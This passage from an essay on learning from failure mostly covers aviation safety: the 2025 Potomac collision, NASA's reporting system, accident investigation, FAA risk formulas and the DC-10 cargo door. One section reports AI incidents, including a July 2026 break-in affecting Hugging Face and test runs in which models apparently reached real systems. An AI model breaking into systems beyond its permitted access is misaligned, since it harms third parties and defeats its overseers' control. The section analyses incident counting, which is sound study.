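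*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's launch study and Haunschild and Sullivan's study among those with a similar design, but does not claim to refute either. The launch study is more vulnerable to the design's bias, because the method tends to produce the study's main result, that organisations learn more from failures than from successes. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result, which concerns the variety of causes, is less vulnerable, though airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones, so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate. The finding about obvious near misses is harder to dismiss on these grounds, since an error that affected all near misses alike would not make airlines appear to learn from only one kind.

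Organisations may also draw false lessons from regression to the mean. Suppose an airline averages two incidents a year and has five in one year by bad luck. It will probably have about two the next year, and its managers may credit a new training programme with a 60% improvement. Haunschild and Sullivan considered this explanation for their finding that airlines learn from repeated single-cause events. They thought it unlikely because regression to the mean should also have affected events with several causes.

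Changes in reporting can distort the results in either direction. If an accident makes staff more willing to report small problems, an airline that is learning will seem to get worse. An airline can also seem to improve without becoming any safer if managers punish people who report incidents. Haunschild and Sullivan noted that a computerised surveillance system introduced in 1984 had greatly increased the number of reported incidents. They therefore separately analysed accidents, which are difficult to hide, and still found that varied causes predicted fewer accidents later.

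### How attention to safety fades

Even if an organisation learns from a serious failure, its attention to safety may not last. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) that organisations alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals, such as innovation or efficiency. A serious error pushes them towards safety, but as its effect weakens, they return to other goals and become more likely to make another serious error.

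They developed this theory from NASA's two shuttle accidents and tested it on 146 pharmaceutical companies between 1997 and 2004. A company counted as having made a serious error if it had to withdraw a drug for safety reasons, had to add a prominent new warning to a drug's label, or was refused regulatory approval for a drug. The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the companies made such an error. Afterwards, these companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but the extra caution then declined. Polidoro said that no company in the sample had managed to focus strongly on both safety and innovation at once.

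Patents and clinical trials measure attention only indirectly, and they don't show whether a company's drugs became safer. A company that has just lost a drug may also apply for fewer patents because it has less money. But the researchers suggest plausible reasons for forgetting, such as staff turnover, reorganisation, new leaders and pressure from investors. Even if NASA had kept 89% of what it learned from Challenger each year, as Madsen and Desai estimated for failures, only about 14% would have remained when Columbia was lost 17 years later.

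### The collision over the Potomac

A midair collision in Washington followed years of near misses that had drawn little attention. At 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, a regional jet flying for American Airlines was about to land at Reagan National Airport when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and all three on the helicopter died. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls it the deadliest aviation accident in the United States since November 2001.

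The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path that ran along the river and under the approach to one of the airport's shorter runways. Helicopters on that part of the route had to stay at or below 200 feet. This one was at almost 280 feet, and its pilots may have seen a lower figure on their altimeters. The route was dangerous even for pilots who followed it exactly. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues ‘Urgent’ Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic*, a helicopter at the permitted height could pass only 75 feet below a jet on the normal descent path.

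The last defence was visual separation, which relied on the helicopter's pilots to see the jet and avoid it. They told the controller that they had it in sight, but it was dark and they may have been looking at another aircraft. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) lists controllers' heavy reliance on visual separation among the causes given in the final report.

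The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, already had data on the danger. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights between October 2021 and December 2024. In that time, commercial aircraft and helicopters came close to each other 15,214 times, about 13 times a day. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

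Those 85 encounters without a collision were too few to show that the route was safe. By the rule of three, the chance of a collision in each such encounter could still have been as high as 3.5%. With about 26 encounters a year, that would have meant nearly one collision a year. The airport's longer history suggests that the true risk was much lower, but the encounters alone were not enough to rule out that rate.

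General Aviation News' *NTSB* (2026) reports that local controllers and helicopter operators had also warned the FAA and recommended changes, but the FAA did not act on them. It had rejected requests to move the route. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to the runway approach, for not regularly reviewing helicopter routes and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

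Hindsight makes this pattern easier to see, because investigators knew which airport to look at, while the FAA oversees a great many. But the investigators counted the close encounters within six weeks of the accident, using existing data, and the FAA could have done the same calculation in 2023. A near collision between two aircraft also meets both of Madsen's conditions, because everyone in aviation recognises it and knows that it can lead to a fatal accident. Each encounter near the airport ended safely, though, and at 13 a day they had become part of normal work, so they would not look alarming until somebody added them up.

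The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport within two days of the collision. On 11 March, the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* urged it to ban helicopters from the dangerous part of Route 4 when aircraft were using the runway the jet had been approaching, and to find another route for the helicopters. The FAA permanently closed that part of the route the same month. The closure was cheap and needed no new technology, and the FAA could have made it before anyone died.

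The NTSB voted on its findings on 27 January 2026 and published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, three weeks later. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* counts 74 findings and 50 recommendations to the FAA, the Army and two government departments. AVweb's *NTSB DCA midair collision was preventable* reports that 48 of the recommendations were new. Closing the route dealt with the most urgent problem. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, so fixing the wider problems, such as how the FAA reviews its routes and uses its data, depends on the FAA and the other recipients continuing the work after the public has lost interest.

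### More AI failures or more searching?

An accident can also change how many other failures people know about. The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 had a real victim, Hugging Face, so it was much harder to overlook than a strange result in a laboratory. Anthropic had acknowledged no similar incidents before then, but it acknowledged four over the next seven weeks. Someone following the news could have concluded that AI models had suddenly become more dangerous.

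But all four incidents had happened before Anthropic began searching. The increase in known cases at Anthropic therefore came from looking at old records. The number of known incidents depends on three quantities:

known incidents = test runs × chance of an incident per run × chance that someone finds it

A company that goes from checking 2% of its transcripts to checking all of them should expect to find about 50 times as many incidents, even if its models behave as before. The models could also be getting more dangerous, but a list of disclosures can't show whether they are.

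To compare failure rates over time, a company would have to sort incidents by the date they happened, search earlier and later periods equally thoroughly, and divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which the failure was possible. The choice of runs makes a great difference. Anthropic's first search found about one affected run in 23,500, compared with about one in five when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5. These rates aren't directly comparable, because every run in the institute's test had internet access, whereas many of Anthropic's runs may have had no way to reach a real system. Giving old and new models the same sealed test would allow a better comparison, since researchers could watch every run equally closely.

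### Using the attention after an accident

A visible accident can bring money and authority that years of warnings could not. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The weaknesses of American air traffic control were already well known, but the accident led Congress to fund more radar and, two years later, to create the agency that became the FAA. On a smaller scale, Anthropic's search found real faults that might have stayed in the records much longer without OpenAI's accident.

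That attention can also be too narrow. Suppose ten kinds of fault each account for a tenth of an organisation's risk. If one causes an accident and the organisation eliminates that kind of fault, 90% of the original risk remains. The accident may suggest that this kind of fault was more common than people thought, so it deserves some extra effort, but rarely all of it.

A remedy for one disaster can help cause another. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have strong cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The door worked as its designers intended, but they had planned for an attacker in the cabin, and it also kept out the captain, who could have saved the aircraft.

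After an incident draws attention, organisations should probably look for the wider type of fault as well as the particular one, as Reason suggested. After the Washington collision, the FAA searched its traffic data for other places where helicopters and airliners came too close, and found a problem with sightseeing helicopters in Las Vegas. Anthropic's first search, by contrast, covered only the setting most like OpenAI's accident.

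Organisations can also use the period after an accident to set up routines that continue once attention fades. A rule requiring the FAA to review every helicopter route each year and publish the number of close encounters would be easier to pass soon after a collision than ten years later. Staff would then have to look at the figures even in years without an accident.

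## How aviation collects reports and investigates accidents

The United States has collected reports of aviation near misses through a national system since 1976. The system grew out of an accident that killed 92 people. Six weeks before that accident, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and survived.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, bad weather stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, diverted to Dulles Airport in Virginia. It was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles from Dulles when a controller cleared it for the approach without mentioning a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from the airport, killing everyone on board.

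The plan view on the crew's approach chart, drawn from above, gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch that crossed the mountain. The profile view, drawn from the side, gave no altitudes beyond six miles out, where the minimum was 1,800 feet. According to FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum on the way down, discussed it with his crew and concluded that it no longer applied. The crew expected the controller to give them an altitude limit if they needed one, while the controller expected them to keep clear of the ground themselves.

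In October, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had also descended to 1,800 feet too early. They landed safely, looked at the chart again and realised their mistake. They reported it through an anonymous programme that United had started that January. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and went through the approach with several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent a notice to its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received it.

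United investigated the report promptly, but its check on the chart was weak. Even if ten pilots had read the chart correctly, as many as one in four pilots in general could still have misread it, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The pilots in the check also read it on the ground, not in cloud after a change of destination.

The FAA had also received warnings. According to the NTSB, the US Air Force questioned the approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA wrote to the FAA that the confusion over clearances was potentially disastrous. That December, the FAA sent controllers a notice telling them to guard against misunderstandings, but cancelled it six months later. In 1974, controllers still didn't have to include an altitude in every approach clearance. A national reporting system could have passed United's experience on to TWA, but it would not have made the FAA act on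 TWA's warning.

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. In May 1975, the FAA set up a reporting programme and promised not to discipline people over incidents reported within five days, except for accidents, crimes and serious misconduct. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's admission that its role in enforcing the rules would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

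### From report to alert

Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send a report to NASA, and nearly all reports now arrive electronically. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They look for hazards that need a quick warning, group reports about the same event and choose some for full analysis. An analyst may call the reporter to clarify a detail.

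The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts then remove anything in the text that could identify the people involved. For example, they often replace an airport's name with the code "ZZZ". NASA destroys the original report after the edited version enters a public database. The analysts include retired controllers and mechanics and active and retired pilots, but NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

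If a report describes a hazard, NASA can alert whoever has the power to correct it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an FAA office, but it can't order them to respond. Urgent warnings go out as alert bulletins and the rest as "For Your Information" notices. In 2023, one of these notices concerned a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting, which ran in one direction on the pilots' chart and another on the controllers'. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and said it should have the charts corrected by 5 October. This was a latent failure much like the one at Dulles, because pilots and controllers could each have followed their own chart and still surprised one another.

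By April 2026, the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The monthly figures in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) and an early review by Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) show that the number of alerts has not grown with the number of reports.

| Period | Reports | Alerts | Reports per alert |
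|---|---|---|---|
| First three months of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | 130 | 11 |
| June 2026 | 11,992 | 35 | 343 |

Part of the explanation is that airlines now forward copies of the reports their own staff file. In a 2025 filing, its *Supporting Statement*, NASA expects about 126,000 reports a year, 107,100 of them from airlines. Many probably describe hazards that somebody is already dealing with. But the contract for processing them costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, which doesn't pay for much analysis. Some years ago, Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997. Analysts read every report but fully processed only 20%.

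### Just culture and the reckless pilot

The ASRS protects reporters in two ways. The FAA can't use a report as evidence in an enforcement case unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It also waives the fine or licence suspension for a violation, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter filed within ten days, and the reporter had not been found in violation of the rules in the previous five years. It excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show the person isn't competent to fly. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

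These rules are an example of what safety specialists call a "just culture", in which an organisation doesn't punish people for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but does punish gross negligence and deliberate harm. European aviation law has included a similar definition since 2014. The principle is easy to apply to an honest slip, such as misreading a chart, but harder to apply to an error that is also reckless.

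Suppose a captain who is running late approaches a wet runway much too fast. His airline requires pilots to abandon such a landing and try again. He knows this but lands anyway, and the aircraft stops just before the end of the runway. Nobody else notices how close it came, and he reports it to NASA the next day.

The captain can't get the waiver, because he broke the rule deliberately. But the FAA can't use his report against him, since there was no accident and presumably no crime. If a controller also complains, the FAA can punish him on the controller's evidence. Otherwise he will escape punishment, and NASA can't warn his airline about him.

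That is a real drawback, because he might do it again with passengers on board. The argument for accepting it is that without the protection he would have said nothing, so the FAA would have been no better able to stop him and nobody would have learnt about the hazard. This is convincing only if protection leads people to report, and Denmark provides some evidence that it does. In 2001, it passed a law that guaranteed confidentiality and freedom from punishment to people who reported most types of aviation incident, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

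The airline faces a harder decision if it finds out. In his 1997 book, James Reason recommended a "substitution test", which asks whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. The captain broke the rule, but almost any captain might have done the same. A Flight Safety Foundation study published in 2017 found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not ready to land. Punishing this captain would do little to change the others, so the airline needs to find out why its pilots ignore the rule. The case for discipline would be much stronger if his first officer had twice told him to abandon the landing, because most captains would have heeded such a clear warning.

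American airlines handle such cases through their own Aviation Safety Action Programs. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union considers each report and agrees on a response, which may be extra training. The programme can exclude cases of intentional disregard for safety. Unlike NASA, the committee can speak to the pilot and check what he did next. British Airways developed an influential in-house system for collecting and analysing staff reports. *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Duke, 2001) calls it a model for American airlines. The FAA has a similar programme for its controllers, and Flight Safety Foundation describes how the controllers found faults in newly introduced air traffic software.

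### Why counting reports can mislead

People choose whether to report, so the reports aren't a random sample of what goes wrong. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace has more reason to file than one who was merely confused by a chart, because a controller may have noticed and the waiver could save the pilot's licence. The FAA warns that people generally shouldn't use ASRS data to estimate how common a problem is or whether it is growing, although the data can be very effective for identifying hazards.

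Reports from charter operators to a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, that winter weather may have raised the January figure, or that people may have been reporting less. If pilots had reported 50% of events in January and 35% in June, reports would have fallen by about the same amount with no change in safety.

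NASA once tried to get better figures by surveying samples of pilots about what had happened to them during a set period. Because the researchers selected the pilots, the results should not have depended on who felt like reporting. But *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies, 2009) raised serious concerns about the data. For example, unusually many answers ended in 0 or 5, which suggests that pilots rounded them.

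A single report can still be valuable without statistics. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which a crew got a warning about the slats, the movable panels on the front edge of the wings. They declared an emergency and landed safely. The maintenance log already had two entries about the same problem, so the report showed that mechanics had twice returned the aircraft to service without fixing the fault.

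NASA doesn't verify the reports it publishes, and publishing one doesn't mean anyone will act on it. In August 2026, its newsletter included a controller's account of a small aircraft crossing the path of a jet bound for Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. The small aircraft wasn't in contact with the controller, and the two were on a collision course until both changed altitude. The controller begged for a review of the approach and wrote that colleagues had been "screaming about this for years".

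### Events that nobody reports

Crews can't report mistakes they haven't noticed, and they rarely report ones that have become habits. Airlines look for these mistakes in recorded flight data. A modern airliner records hundreds of measurements, including its speed, height, engine power and the position of its controls. Airlines that use flight-data monitoring download the recordings after ordinary flights, and software searches them for anything outside set limits, such as a steep descent close to the ground. International standards have required this for large airliners since 2005, although American airlines do it under voluntary programmes.

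Because the software checks every recorded flight, the airline also knows how many approaches were recorded at each airport and can work out how often they were too fast. It could not do this from pilots' reports alone.

Airlines usually limit who can find out which crew was flying. If analysts need to know why something happened, a trusted go-between, often a pilot chosen by the union, contacts the crew. American rules bar the FAA from using data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

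Recorded data can show investigators what a crew did on earlier flights as well as on the one that crashed. In 2014, a Gulfstream business jet failed to take off from an airfield in Bedford, Massachusetts, and ran off the end of the runway, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had forgotten to release the gust lock, which stops the control surfaces from moving in the wind while an aircraft is parked. They would have discovered this if they had moved the controls through their full range before take-off, as the checklist required. The NTSB found from recorded data that the pilots had skipped or cut short this check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

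The National Business Aviation Association then examined about 144,000 flights by other business aircraft. Crews had skipped the check or done only part of it on about 18% of them. Nearly all those flights ended safely, and a pilot who always skips a check is unlikely to report it, so a reporting system could have missed this habit indefinitely.

The software finds only the events it has been programmed to detect. An airline that had never thought about gust locks might not have programmed it to detect incomplete control checks. Recordings also show what an aircraft did but rarely why. If United had monitored its flights in 1974, it could have discovered that one of them was far too low near Mount Weather, even if the crew had never realised. But it would still have needed the crew to explain that they had misunderstood the clearance.

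### Investigation without blame

Most countries investigate aviation accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that has governed international civil aviation since the 1940s. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators must not apportion blame or liability. Police and courts may hold separate inquiries. The annex also restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, because people are likely to say less if they expect their words to be used in court.

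The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the one where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative. The representatives can bring advisers, often including the manufacturer's engineers. The investigators should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year. The other countries can comment on a draft of the final report before the investigators publish it.

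Investigators need the manufacturer because nobody else knows the design as well, but the manufacturer has an interest in finding the pilots at fault. Under Annex 13, the manufacturer's engineers can therefore take part, but an independent authority controls the evidence and writes the conclusions. In the United States, the NTSB also bars lawyers and insurers from its investigative teams. The conflict remains, since investigators may still depend on the manufacturer's tests and simulations. But the arrangement is much better than the one for the Therac-25, where the manufacturer largely investigated its own machine.

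The investigators also need to be independent of the regulator, whose decisions may have contributed to the accident. When Flight 514 crashed, the NTSB was still attached to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1975, during the investigation. In its report on the crash, the NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the confusion over clearances as a contributing factor. It also blamed the FAA for the route that led to the 2025 Washington collision.

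Investigators find it hard to avoid blame entirely. The NTSB has to state a "probable cause", and for Flight 514 it named the crew's decision to descend. It attributed that decision to unclear air traffic procedures, but added that the captain should have been able to tell from the chart that 1,800 feet was too low. A reader could easily take this as blaming the captain. American law limits the consequences by barring the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but newspapers can still quote them.

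### Following up recommendations

The NTSB made 14 recommendations after the accident. The FAA told controllers to give altitude restrictions on approaches of this kind, and clarified what pilots should do after receiving a clearance. It also added an alarm to controllers' radar displays to warn them of aircraft at the wrong altitude. Finally, it required airliners to carry a ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are getting dangerously close to the ground. The NTSB believed such a system would have prevented the crash.

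Only a regulator can make a change compulsory, for example through an airworthiness directive, but investigators can make their recommendations awkward to ignore. Under Annex 13, a country that receives a recommendation from another has 90 days to say what it will do or why it won't act, and American law gives the Department of Transportation the same deadline for replying to the NTSB. The NTSB publishes the correspondence and labels the response acceptable or unacceptable. It keeps a recommendation open, sometimes for many years, until the recipient has done enough or the NTSB concludes that the recipient never will. The NTSB has long reported that recipients eventually act on about four in five recommendations.

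A regulator can be right to reject an investigator's recommendation, because it also has to consider how a rule would affect people outside the aircraft. The NTSB has repeatedly urged the FAA to require separate seats with restraints for children under two, who can travel on an adult's lap. The FAA declined because parents would have to buy an extra ticket, and some would drive instead, which is much more dangerous. In 2003, Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated that the rule would prevent about 0.4 deaths of young children a year in air crashes, and that total deaths would rise if more than about 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving.

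Under this division of work, a regulator can use costs as an excuse not to act, or agree to a change and then take ten years to make it. Tracking makes the delay public, but the fault remains in service until the change is made. The NTSB can also close a recommendation because the recipient did what it asked, even if nobody has established that the change worked.

### How much safer has it made flying?

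In the mid-1990s, the United States had a series of major airline accidents. In 1996 alone, the crashes of ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800 killed 340 people. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA responded by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80% in ten years. Its members studied past accidents, estimated how many each possible remedy would have prevented, and agreed to adopt the most promising ones. CAST later began to use reports and flight data from many airlines as well. Warren Randolph, a senior NTSB official, said in AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) that organisations had needed protection from enforcement before they would share their data.

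The FAA says fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, though people often quote the figure as CAST's achievement alone.

Better equipment is probably a large part of the explanation. The FAA reports that ground proximity warnings, including a later version with a built-in map of the terrain, helped cut crashes into terrain from one in three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million, a fall of at least 85%. But the effect of the equipment is hard to separate from that of the system for learning, because the investigation of Flight 514 helped make the original version compulsory and CAST promoted the later one.

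Flying was also getting safer almost everywhere. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per passenger boarding had fallen by about 7% a year worldwide since the late 1960s. At that rate, the risk would fall by about 52% in ten years without any special effort in the United States. An 83% fall is considerably larger, though reporting and investigation also contributed to the worldwide trend.

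Chance matters too, because fatal airline accidents are so rare. CAST began its work after some unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway. The choice of dates also made the improvement look larger, because the ten years ended just before a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. American airlines then had no accident on that scale until the 2025 collision, nearly 16 years later, which is hard to explain by luck alone.

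Evidence about individual faults is more direct. Of the 130 alerts the ASRS sent in its first three months, recipients answered 108 and were taking action on 70. Each action dealt with a specific hazard, but nobody can tell which hazards would otherwise have led to a crash, and NASA accepts that the number of accidents prevented cannot be known.

Accident precursors may indicate earlier than deaths do whether flying is still getting safer. One is the runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Ryan reports in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* that the United States recorded 1,758 incursions of all kinds in the 2024 fiscal year, and that severe ones rose by 44% in 2025. A government audit found that analysts mostly used the data to study individual airports, and that gaps in the information about causes made it harder to look for national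 patterns.

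## How aviation corrects faults in aircraft already in service

A fault found in one aircraft may also exist in hundreds of others of the same type. Airlines usually keep flying them while the manufacturer designs a repair and the regulator sets a deadline for it. This generally works well, but engineers already knew about the faults that destroyed a DC-10 near Paris in 1974 and a Boeing 737 MAX in Ethiopia in 2019.

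### From a fault report to a changed fleet

Under 14 CFR 21.3 (reprinted in ARSA, 2023), American companies that hold the approval for a design or make approved parts must report certain failures to the FAA. These include fires, engine failures and flight-control malfunctions.

The company must report such a failure within 24 hours of determining that it has occurred. Under the exceptions that ARSA (2023) reprinted, it doesn't have to report a failure that it attributes to improper maintenance or use. A manufacturer that wrongly blames a mechanic can therefore leave the failure unreported without knowingly breaking the rule. Airlines and repair stations provide a partial check because they must file their own reports under the rules listed in the FAA's *AC 21-9B* (2010).

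The manufacturer usually sends airlines a service bulletin, which lists the affected aircraft and explains how to inspect or modify them. Manufacturers also use bulletins for minor improvements. In the United States, an airline can generally postpone or ignore a bulletin unless the regulator makes it compulsory.

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive to correct it. A directive often refers to the manufacturer's bulletin for the technical steps, so mechanics may do the same work under either. But once a directive's deadline has passed, nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply, and each flight is a separate violation. An airline that wants to fix the fault another way needs the FAA's approval.

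An FAA engineer first investigates the fault and estimates the risk, and a review board decides what to do. The FAA then normally publishes a proposal, considers comments and issues a final rule, but in an emergency it can skip the comments and send a directive straight to operators. A new rule listed by ARSA (2026) requires operators of certain Embraer aircraft to inspect both sides of the tail for excessive play. The FAA published it on 1 June 2026, and it took effect on 6 July.

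The deadline for complying with an airworthiness directive may be a date or a number of flights or flying hours. For the most serious faults it is "before further flight", which grounds the aircraft until mechanics have done the work. Regulators can also ground a whole aircraft type before anyone has designed a repair. The operator must record how and when it complied with each directive, and when any repeat inspection is due. An inspector or later owner often relies on that record instead of opening up the aircraft.

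### Estimating the risk of waiting

Before 2011, FAA engineers relied largely on their own judgement to decide whether a fault in an airliner was serious enough for a directive. They now use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM. The FAA released a draft revision for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft, FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, gives this formula for a fault that occurs at a constant rate:

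fleet risk = F × U × Σ × T × CP × FIR

The first four terms give the expected number of times the fault will occur. Multiplying by CP, the conditional probability, gives the expected number of accidents. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the average share of people on board who die in that kind of accident. Multiplying by FIR gives a result in "weighted events", so an accident that kills everyone counts as 1 and one that kills half counts as 0.5. Engineers multiply this by the number of people on board to get expected deaths.

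The handbook uses the example of an imaginary airliner whose entertainment system has a capacitor that can short-circuit. In one of nine short circuits, the heat burned through the metal case around the capacitor.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Short circuits per flight hour | 9 in 8.64 million hours |
| U | Hours flown per aircraft per day | 2.1 |
| Σ | Average number of aircraft | 335 |
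| T | Days until the last aircraft retires | 12,053 |
| CP | Chance that a short circuit causes a crash | 1/9 × 1/20 × 9/10 = 0.005 |
| FIR | Share of people on board who die | 0.68 |

The fleet will fly about 8.5 million more hours and should have about 8.8 short circuits. That means 0.044 crashes, or 0.03 weighted events. With 78 people on each aircraft, the FAA would expect 2.3 deaths over 33 years if it did nothing.

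Engineers compare such results with a set of limits. These are guidelines, and the review board can depart from them.

| Estimated risk | Limit |
|---|---|
| To the fleet over its remaining life, without a directive | 0.02 weighted events, or 3 deaths if the aircraft holds at least 150 people |
| To one person per flight hour, without a directive | 1 in 10 million |
| To the fleet while the repair is under way | 0.02 weighted events or 3 deaths |
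| The same, when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | 0.0067 weighted events or 1 death |
| To one person per flight hour during the repair | Consider urgent action above 1 in a million; carry no passengers above 1 in 100,000 |

The capacitor's risk is over the 0.02 limit, so the FAA would probably issue a directive. The manufacturer needs a year to prepare replacement parts, and airlines then get two years to fit them. If they work at a steady pace, the average aircraft flies for two years before its repair. With 562 aircraft in service, the chance of a crash before the repairs are finished is about 1 in 220, and the risk is 0.003 weighted events, well under the limit.

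The weakest input is the 1 in 20 chance that a burned-through case starts an uncontrollable fire, because the engineers estimated it by judgement. The handbook's worksheet gives 1 in 4 for the same step. Using that figure would raise the lifetime risk from 0.03 to 0.15, while using 1 in 40 would lower it to 0.015 and remove the main reason for a directive.

The FAA recommends trying high and low values for uncertain inputs but tells engineers not to make deliberately pessimistic estimates, which could divert staff from more serious faults. For a fault that has never occurred in n hours, they can use a rate of 0.693/n, less than a quarter of the rule-of-three bound of 3/n. A best estimate like this is reasonable for ranking hundreds of faults but riskier for deciding whether an aircraft should keep carrying passengers. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment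 Methodology* (2022) warns that ignoring uncertainty in the failure rate could mislead the people making these decisions.

Metal fatigue needs a different calculation because old parts fail more often than new ones. Engineers commonly assume that the share of parts that have failed by age t is 1 − exp(−(t/η)^β), where η is the age by which 63% have failed and β describes how quickly the risk rises. For aluminium structures the handbook uses β = 4, so the failure rate rises eightfold when the age doubles. Engineers then multiply the result by the chance that nobody notices the crack in time. In the handbook's example of a cracked wing, engineers estimated this chance at 1 in 20 because leaking fuel had revealed all three known cracks.

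### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 entered service in 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so the air pressure inside pushed against the latches. An electric motor turned the latches around rollers on the door frame, and a baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle to slide locking pins into place. If the latches hadn't turned far enough, the pins were supposed to jam and stop the handle. But the linkage could bend, so a strong person could still force the handle down. The warning light in the cockpit then went out as if the door were locked.

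The cabin floor made this much more dangerous. If the door blew off, the hold would lose its pressure at once, and the air in the cabin could push the floor down onto the cables that controlled the tail. During a ground test in May 1970, a door burst open and part of the floor collapsed. The manufacturer blamed the mechanic who had closed the door, and added a small vent door that was meant to stay open unless the main door was locked.

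On 12 June 1972, a handler in Detroit used his knee to force down the cargo door handle on American Airlines Flight 96. The door blew off at nearly 12,000 feet over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the controls. Captain Bryce McCormick returned to Detroit by steering partly with the engines, which he had practised in a simulator on his own initiative. The cabin was mostly empty, so the floor was carrying little weight. By the earlier test for telling a working defence from luck, the survival of all 67 people on board was largely luck.

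The FAA's Los Angeles office began drafting an airworthiness directive. But John Shaffer, the head of the FAA, and Jackson McGowen, who ran the manufacturer's Douglas division, agreed by telephone that the company would handle the problem through service bulletins. People later called this the "gentleman's agreement". One bulletin added a small window through which a handler could check a locking pin. Another, in July, added a support plate to stop the linkage bending. That month the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a lock that nobody could force, along with vents to relieve the pressure on the floor, but the FAA ordered neither.

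That June, Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, which built the fuselage as a subcontractor, wrote in a memo that more doors seemed certain to open over the next 20 years, and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair's managers didn't pass his warning on to Douglas, partly because they feared their company would have to pay for the changes.

Turkish Airlines took delivery of a DC-10 in December 1972. Factory records stamped by inspectors listed the support plate as fitted in July, but workers had not fitted it. The locking pins were also badly adjusted, which made it easier to close the handle when the latches weren't secure.

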